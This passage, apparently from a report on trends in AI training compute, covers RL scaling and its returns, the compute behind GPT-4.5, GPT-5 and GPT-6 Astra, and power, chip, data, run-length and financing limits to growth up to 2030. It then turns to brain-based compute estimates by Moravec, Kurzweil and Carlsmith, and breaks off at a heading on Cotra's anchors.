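R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the best recipe in one set of tests, which means that reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching 10%.

Some changes in method affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. For example, computing the network's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. A method that looked better in a short run could also have a lower ceiling.

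The researchers then combined the best choices and trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The run was small by frontier standards. At 10% utilisation, which is plausible for RL, it would have used about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-3's training compute.

The ceiling applies only to one model and one set of problems, and allowing longer answers raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that better pre-training makes RL more productive.

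A developer partway up the curve may not be able to tell where it will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the saturating curve and a simple logarithmic trend to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, and both curves fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic trend, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

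In the same experiments, RL most often made a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, however, a set of puzzles the original model rarely solved before RL, one model's first-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success rate within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

### Does RL yield less than pre-training?

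Ord thinks compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL) yields much less than compute spent on pre-training. He estimates that matching the gain from the hundredfold increase in pre-training compute between early GPT generations would take 1,000 times as much inference compute. He also estimates that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, which implies a million times as much RL compute.

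The factor of a million for RL is uncertain because it comes from multiplying rough estimates. One of Ord's two sources for the factor of 1,000 is Jones's work on Hex, where ten times the training compute had about the same effect as 15 times the compute during play. By that measure, 100 times the training compute matches 225 times the inference compute, which lowers the factor for RL to about 50,000.

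Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that slopes estimated from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes are weak evidence. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply with compute as an older method. Epoch AI also considers the inference burden temporary. An OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a newer one needed about 5 million that December for the same score.

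Even if Ord's figure of a million is right, RL can yield more per FLOP than pre-training. His estimate implies that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves ability a third as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But when RL uses only 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL also takes only 1% as much additional compute. If ability rises with the logarithm of each and the gains add up, the next FLOP of RL then improves ability about 33 times as much as the next FLOP of pre-training. The two gains are equal when RL uses a third as much compute as pre-training, so the best split would give RL a quarter of the total.

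Epoch AI is more optimistic, and judged that tripling the compute for post-training (everything after pre-training, including RL) was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. That would put the break-even point at or above equal amounts of the two. Either way, as RL approaches the size of pre-training, it no longer gives large gains for little compute, and a developer then has good reason to scale up both.

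### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve mainly through larger pre-training. *GPT 4.5* quotes its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". Epoch AI's FLOP estimates imply that the model was trained with only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. The target may have included gains in efficiency, or the estimates may be wrong. GPT-4.5 cost users 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token.

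Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

That doesn't mean pre-training had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 scored at least as high as this trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. If the real increase was only threefold, it did better than the trend. But developers could get similar gains in other ways for much less money.

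GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, though Epoch AI concluded that it had very likely used less training compute. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, so tripling post-training compute would have added only about 2% to the total. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training techniques let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the reduction varies between benchmarks.

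OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5 and produced a better model than GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and the compute for experiments. RL requires a model to attempt problems repeatedly, which is slower and more expensive for a large model. Good problems also take time to write and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently outperforming OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

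OpenAI hasn't confirmed this account, and the comparison covers only the final training runs. The company's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-5's total would also be higher if it included the compute of any larger model that wrote some of its training data.

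Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, a rate that couldn't last much more than a year before reasoning made up most of total training compute.

### The return to larger pre-training

The prediction appears to have been right, since OpenAI called the GPT-6 Astra run its largest ever. But a larger run doesn't necessarily mean more pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and that statement doesn't specify how the compute was divided.

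Two other pieces of evidence bear more directly on pre-training. *GPT 6* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying in April 2026 that he thought of GPT-5.5, then code-named Spud, "as a new base, as a new pre-train". OpenAI's pre-training loss has also fallen faster since early 2026, which is consistent with a larger pre-training run, though better methods could explain it.

The case is weaker for Anthropic's Claude Mythos class of models, also from 2026. The same doubt applies to Kaplan's curve for Anthropic's pre-training loss. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Without figures from Anthropic, claims about the size of these models should be treated as rumour.

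Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as "lightly looped", citing an outside commentator rather than OpenAI. A looped model passes each token through some of its layers more than once. If the description is correct, the 6ND rule would underestimate Astra's training compute, because N counts each parameter only once.

Astra is also some evidence against Ord's forecast. In October 2025 he concluded that only inference compute was left to scale, so further gains would mostly require longer reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used substantially fewer output tokens, so the improvement didn't come from longer answers. Each of its tokens may take more compute, however, so the saving in FLOP could be smaller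 or absent.

### Compute that never reaches a released model

OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024, but that share could have been unusual. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of training each company's released models.

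| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%. Three companies are too few to show whether those behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that idea, but Z.ai doesn't.

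These shares measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix failed jobs or set up the next test, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and inference for users, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The boundary between R&D and inference is getting harder to draw. Much of the work in RL is inference, because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them. According to Axios, OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that this use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month.

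### Capacity for running agents

Raw computing power has become a less reliable guide to how much inference the world's chips can do. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the chips' capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6× in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6×. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

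The likely reason is that waiting for data from memory slows chips even more when a model generates one token at a time than it does in training. Faster memory and better connections between chips can therefore raise output even if peak FLOP/s stays the same. A count of H100-equivalents based on peak speed would not reflect that improvement.

### What should a trend chart plot?

The total compute used to train the finished model is still the best measure for a chart that begins with Theseus. The total should include RL, along with the compute used to generate the model's answers during RL, and the chart should show pre-training separately where the figures exist. This keeps the total comparable with the older data, which usually cover all of a system's training. A chart of pre-training alone would miss about half of Grok 4's training compute.

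Other questions need a different vertical axis.

| Quantity | What it is good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | Testing the scaling laws for loss | RL and everything after it |
| Total training compute | Comparing finished models over decades | Experiments, models that wrote training data, and inference |
| A lab's R&D compute | Estimating what progress costs | Which models and methods the spending produced |
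| Inference compute per task | Comparing the cost of a given result | The cost of training, and how quickly prices fall |
| Agentic inference capacity | Estimating how much work AI systems can do at once | How capable each system is |

R&D compute would be the better measure for explaining progress, since it includes the experiments that lead to better methods. But usable figures exist for only a few companies and years, so it can't yet replace training compute on a long-run chart.

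Any chart of ability against training compute also needs to show how much inference compute each model used. In Ord's reading of the o1 results, one model with a fixed amount of training scored from 20% to 80% depending on the amount of inference compute.

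## Can training compute keep growing at this rate?

Training compute can probably keep growing at its recent pace until about 2028, because companies are already building large enough sites. Growth of 5× a year until 2030 is much less certain, because the largest run would then be three times the size judged feasible in the most detailed study of the question.

If training compute grew 5× a year from the 10^27 FLOP used for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it would reach about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. At 3.6× a year, the average since GPT-3, it would reach 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

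An H100 running for nine months at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 9.4 × 10^21 operations. A run of 6 × 10^29 FLOP would therefore need about 67 million H100s, or 33 million in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s in total.

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, is a rough guide to how much power and money chips require. Epoch AI estimated its size at 700,000 H100-equivalents, its power at 1.1 gigawatts (GW) and its cost at $35 billion. At those ratios, 33 million H100-equivalents would need 52 GW and cost $1.7 trillion. If operations per watt keep growing 1.28× a year and operations per dollar 1.35× a year, as they have recently, the figures for 2030 fall to about 20 GW and $500 billion. That much power is still ten times what OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of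 2025.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
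| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the cluster | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking the constraints together, the study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, is likely to be feasible. Reaching that level from GPT-6 Astra in four years would require growth of 3.8× a year. The study therefore supports growth at roughly the average pace since GPT-3, but not at 5× a year.

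### Power

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needs 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A later paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030.

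The supply estimate is rougher. Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that non-AI uses would take 60 GW. If the largest company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 GW.

Power for AI has since grown faster than in the study's central case, which gave the largest company about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. These are forecasts, and construction can fall behind schedule, but completed sites have also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

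The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In nine months at 40% utilisation, it could perform 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-6 Astra would require about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP in autumn 2028, so Hyperion would be enough if Meta used all of it for a single run. After Colossus 2, though, the computing capacity of the largest site on the list doubles only about every 11 months, compared with every seven months so far. This may be only because companies haven't announced all their sites yet, since they can build one in under two years.

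Delays in getting electricity are a bigger problem than its price. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for new power stations. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten. New American power plants were waiting about five years on average to connect to the grid, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of the wait by using sites that already have a grid connection. Anthropic is getting 1.43 GW for its expansion from five sites with several developers, which is quicker than waiting for one company to find that much power.

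### Chips

Two manufacturing steps limited chip production in 2024: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and making the memory itself. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made to grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of each chip by 44%. At those rates, each year's new chips would add 1.9 to 2.9 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

The actual rate has been near the upper end. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about 6× in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's chips were growing faster. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

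The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, when buyers added the equivalent of about 13 million H100s. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will reach the equivalent of about 137 million H100s by the end of 2027. A run of 6 × 10^29 FLOP on 33 million would use about a quarter of them. The 2024 study assumed that the best-supplied lab could use between 16% and 40% of the world's chips for one run, so by that standard there would be enough chips for a run of this size well before 2030.

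A lab may not want to commit chips to a nine-month training run, because those chips can't serve paying customers in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a finding from May 2026 that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Text, and what could replace it

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives an idea of how much data a run would need. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives

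D = √(20C / 6)

A compute-optimal training run of 6 × 10^29 FLOP would use 1.4 quadrillion tokens (1.4 × 10^15). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, and that this would grow by only 50% by 2030. The estimate could be as low as 100 trillion if it counts only archives already collected, or as high as 3 quadrillion if it includes private data. The largest known training set at the time had about 15 trillion tokens. Training once on all 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

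Images and video might add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI guessed that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and that each image or second is worth 22 tokens, which would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. But it considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second plausible. Developers can also train on the same data several times, while filtering out poor material can remove 80% of it. The estimate of available data is therefore very uncertain, and the size of the training run it could support is even more uncertain, because compute grows with the square of the data.

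A model can also write training text for its successor. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can have a model write many solutions and keep those that pass a test. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this would take if the new model used ten times the training compute of the old one. It had found earlier that step-by-step reasoning takes about ten times as much inference compute and improves answers about as much as ten times the training compute. The old model could therefore write text of the quality the new one needs, and writing it would take about as much compute as training on it. This would double the total compute required, which is a delay of six months if training compute grows 4× a year.

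Training on synthetic data was speculative in 2024. Alibaba's use of synthetic mathematics and code in Qwen3 shows that the method is practical where a program can check the answers. It is less clear whether it works for subjects like history or law, where weak checks let errors through. Models trained on too much model-written text may also get worse.

Reinforcement learning also relaxes the limit somewhat, because it needs problems to solve rather than text to read. If a developer gives half of a run's compute to reinforcement learning, pre-training needs only 29% fewer tokens, because the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, is more pessimistic. It predicts that natural text will run out around 2027–2029 and suggests that reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The BoxNet result, where reinforcement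 learning let a model solve puzzles it had failed in 1,024 attempts, is evidence against the strongest form of that view.

A shortage of text would make extra training compute less useful, and investors might then stop paying for it, even though the shortage itself wouldn't prevent larger training runs.

### Delays inside large clusters

A training run consists of millions of updates, each of which has to finish before the next begins. Each update goes forward and backward through the network's layers in order, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Epoch AI estimated that this takes at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer in a very large cluster. A developer can process more text in each update, but past a certain batch size the extra text helps very little. Larger models have more layers and need more updates, so at some size the run can't finish in time however many chips it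 has. Epoch AI put that size at 3 × 10^30 FLOP or more, at least five times the run that 5× growth implies for 2030.

Distance between data centres need not prevent very large training runs. Suppose a developer links sites across the United States with an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. The distance would add 110 milliseconds to each update, which still allows 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per update, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

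OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute. *GPT 4.5* quotes the OpenAI team as saying that the next tenfold increase will mainly require fault tolerance, the ability to keep going when equipment fails. The 2024 study doesn't model this engineering problem.

### Why training runs will stop getting longer

Longer training runs have accounted for between a fifth and a third of recent growth in training compute, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer that starts early gets more training time, but a rival that waits can buy better chips and use better methods.

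Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget must finish at time T. If it buys its chips and starts at time S, the compute it gets per dollar is

H(S) × (T − S)

where H(S) is the performance per dollar of the chips on sale at S. If H grows at a continuous rate g, setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives a best length of

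T − S = 1/g

With hardware improving at g = 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Improving algorithms are another reason to delay starting a run, so their growth rate adds to g, and including them shortens the best length to 14 or 15 months.

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, updated the rates. With hardware improving 1.35× a year and algorithms 3×, the formula gives

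1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of a training run at 6.1 to 14.2 months. Run length has been growing 1.4× a year. At that rate it would reach the limit in May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve 10× a year, which would lower the limit to 4.6 months, not much longer than the estimated 116 days of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

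The formula may not describe how labs choose the length of a training run. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared it with past runs and found that their lengths were within all of the 2022 limits except the shortest, a 2.5-month limit that also accounted for rising budgets. But the data didn't support the underlying idea that developers choose a length to get the most compute per dollar by a deadline. The existence of some limit is easier to defend than the figure of 8.6 months, because few companies would want to release a model designed two years earlier.

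If run length stops growing in May 2027 and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5× a year to 3.6×. The largest run in 2030 would then use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a third of what it would use if the 5× trend continued. A developer could make up the difference by buying more chips, but the number of chips in the largest run would have to grow about 3.2× a year instead of 2.3×.

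### The labs' share of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than chip production has grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this can't last many more years. At the end of 2025, the two companies together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation. With xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other kinds of AI.

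Epoch AI's example starts the two labs at 20% and has them grow 4× a year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world grows 3×. The labs then grow a third faster:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share of the world's compute would be 36% after two years, 47% after three and 84% after five. Soon after that it would reach 100%, and from then on their compute could grow no faster than the world's. If four or five labs all grew this fast, they would reach that limit sooner.

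Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, so OpenAI may already be slowing down. But world compute capacity grew only 2.6× in the year to November 2026. If it kept growing at that rate and the two labs together kept growing 4× a year, their share of it would rise from 20% to 100% in under four years.

A lab can also expand its largest training run by giving it a larger share of the lab's compute, since that run uses only a small part of it. GPT-6 Astra took about a twentieth of a year's capacity. If that capacity grew 3× a year and the largest run grew 5×, the run would take nearly 40% by 2030. That is possible, but it would leave a smaller share for experiments and paying users.

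### Who pays

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generate has grown 23%. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of the year. Amazon was already close to that point. The Next Web (2026) reported that its cash flow after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

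The companies have begun to borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. The investment firm PIMCO counted $822 billion in future lease payments that the largest cloud companies had committed to but not yet recorded on their balance sheets.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes how Anthropic paid for its expansion. The company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders then supplied nearly $50 billion. Most of it, $34.5 billion, went to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5%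 on the unprotected $4.5 billion. The unprotected rate is higher partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The case shows that investors will lend a young company enormous sums against its future revenue, but most of them wanted a guarantee from a supplier, and Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited amounts. The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, noting an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

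Analysts don't expect spending to keep growing at this rate. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Such forecasts have been far too low before. The consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January of that year to $730 billion by July. But continued growth at this rate also looks implausible. Once the labs can no longer increase their share, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year to keep their compute growing 4× a year, assuming performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, more than 5% of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

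If spending on the largest run and run length both levelled off, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. At 1.49× a year, training compute would double every 21 months, as it did between 1952 and 2010. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a similar slowdown, with growth three to four times slower after 2027–2029 than before.

### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

People have predicted the end of this trend before. In 2020, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Thompson and three colleagues, warned that progress through more computing was rapidly becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable.

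Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, projected the cost of the largest training run by extending OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and using Google's cloud prices. The run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Halving the price of compute every two years would delay the second date by only 11 months. They also calculated that by December 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and AI research to shift from using more compute to developing better algorithms and specialised applications.

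Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling couldn't last, and it had already ended with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. But the largest runs still grew about a thousandfold between late 2021 and September 2026, and compute remained central to the leading labs' strategy. Their argument ruled out one particular growth rate, but it didn't rule out growth of 4× a year for a long time. They also expected coordination between chips to be a serious obstacle, but engineers have so far managed it.

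Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla, started from the slower six-month doubling. It gave a 75% weight to that rate lasting about eight more years from 2022 before growth returned to Moore's law, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18. For 2025, it projected a largest run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, six times the central figure. For 2030, it projected 5 × 10^28, which GPT-6 Astra's successors would reach with growth of only 2.6× a year. The researchers said, however, that they were extending past trends, not giving their best forecast.

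Both analyses assumed less money than the industry went on to spend. Lohn and Musser used the Apollo programme as an example of an extreme cost; the same share of today's economy would be about $450 billion a year. Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies in 2026 is well above that, though it pays for far more than one training run.

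## Can comparisons with the brain date the arrival of general AI?

Comparing computers with the brain can give a rough date for when enough computing power will be affordable. Dating general AI also requires an assumption about how much training a machine needs before it can use that power as well as a brain does. Early forecasters mostly left training out. Ajeya Cotra included it in her 2020 forecast, which had a median of about 2050. That now looks too late, mainly because algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed.

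### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec began comparing computers with the brain in the 1970s, when he was trying to get a computer at Stanford to see. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that the human visual system processes a million-pixel image in about 10,000 simple steps a second, such as picking out edges, with each step covering the whole image. His laboratory's PDP-10 took 160 seconds per step, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Overall, he estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and thought the electronics industry could close the gap in a decade.

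His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted it. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He pointed out that if speed were all that was missing, a slow computer could do the job slowly. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, but no program could do it.

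The partial answer in Moravec's paper was that researchers with faster machines could compare rival methods by experiment. A program that takes two days per picture is very hard to improve by trial and error.

Over the next two decades Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's speed a hundredfold. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. As support, he cited Deep Blue, which had a thirtieth of that power and played chess about as well as Kasparov. The comparison supports his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his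 brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, counted connections instead. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection.

| Forecast | Brain's speed (operations per second) | When hardware would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 | Within a decade, given enough effort |
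| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | The 2020s, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | About 2023, for $1,000 |

Moravec's first forecast was too early because nobody funded the project it assumed. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which would link a million cheap processors at a cost of a few billion dollars. AI researchers instead went on using computers of about a million operations a second until around 1990. He therefore based his later forecasts on when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware.

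Moravec's forecasts of hardware prices have done well. Grace (2015) found that actual prices were within about a factor of three of his 1997 price curve. By 2020, a V100 chip cost around $10,000 and could perform about 10^14 operations a second, ten times the speed he had forecast in 1988 for that price. If performance per dollar improves 1.4× a year, $1,000 will buy the V100's speed in about 2027.

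Kurzweil was much too optimistic about prices. On the same assumptions, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 operations a second in 2023, several hundred times less than either of his estimates for the brain. He put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at one year in 2001 and expected it to keep shrinking. He also counted on special hardware for neural networks that would be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation.

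Neither man thought hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come partly from studying the brain. He has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for AI that can do everything a person can, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). His better-known date of 2045 is for the Singularity, when people would merge with far more powerful machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument for that date, which depends on the computing power produced worldwide each year reaching a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

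Moravec believed that computing power determined the pace of AI progress. In a debate with him, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field could then speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). The leading labs have since moved somewhat in that direction. Staff accounted for less than half the development cost of the large models that Cottier and colleagues studied.

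### How many FLOP/s is a brain worth?

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked what computing speed would be enough to do any mental task a person can, given the right software. He compared this to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks a new one needs. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

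*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his summary, describes four methods.

| Method | What it uses | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Programs that imitate the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Limit | The least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
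| Communication | How fast the brain moves information around | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. On his preferred figures, a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal at each synapse gives

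(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

This leaves out chemical signals other than the standard ones, and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith thought these might matter without adding much to the total, because they are mostly slower or less precise. The limit method is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a brain's operations erase as many bits as a computer's.

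Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. An H100 GPU peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. He stressed that this didn't mean human-level AI was near, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Training Microsoft's 152-layer image network, for example, took about a billion times as much computation as using it to classify one picture.

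### Cotra's anchors

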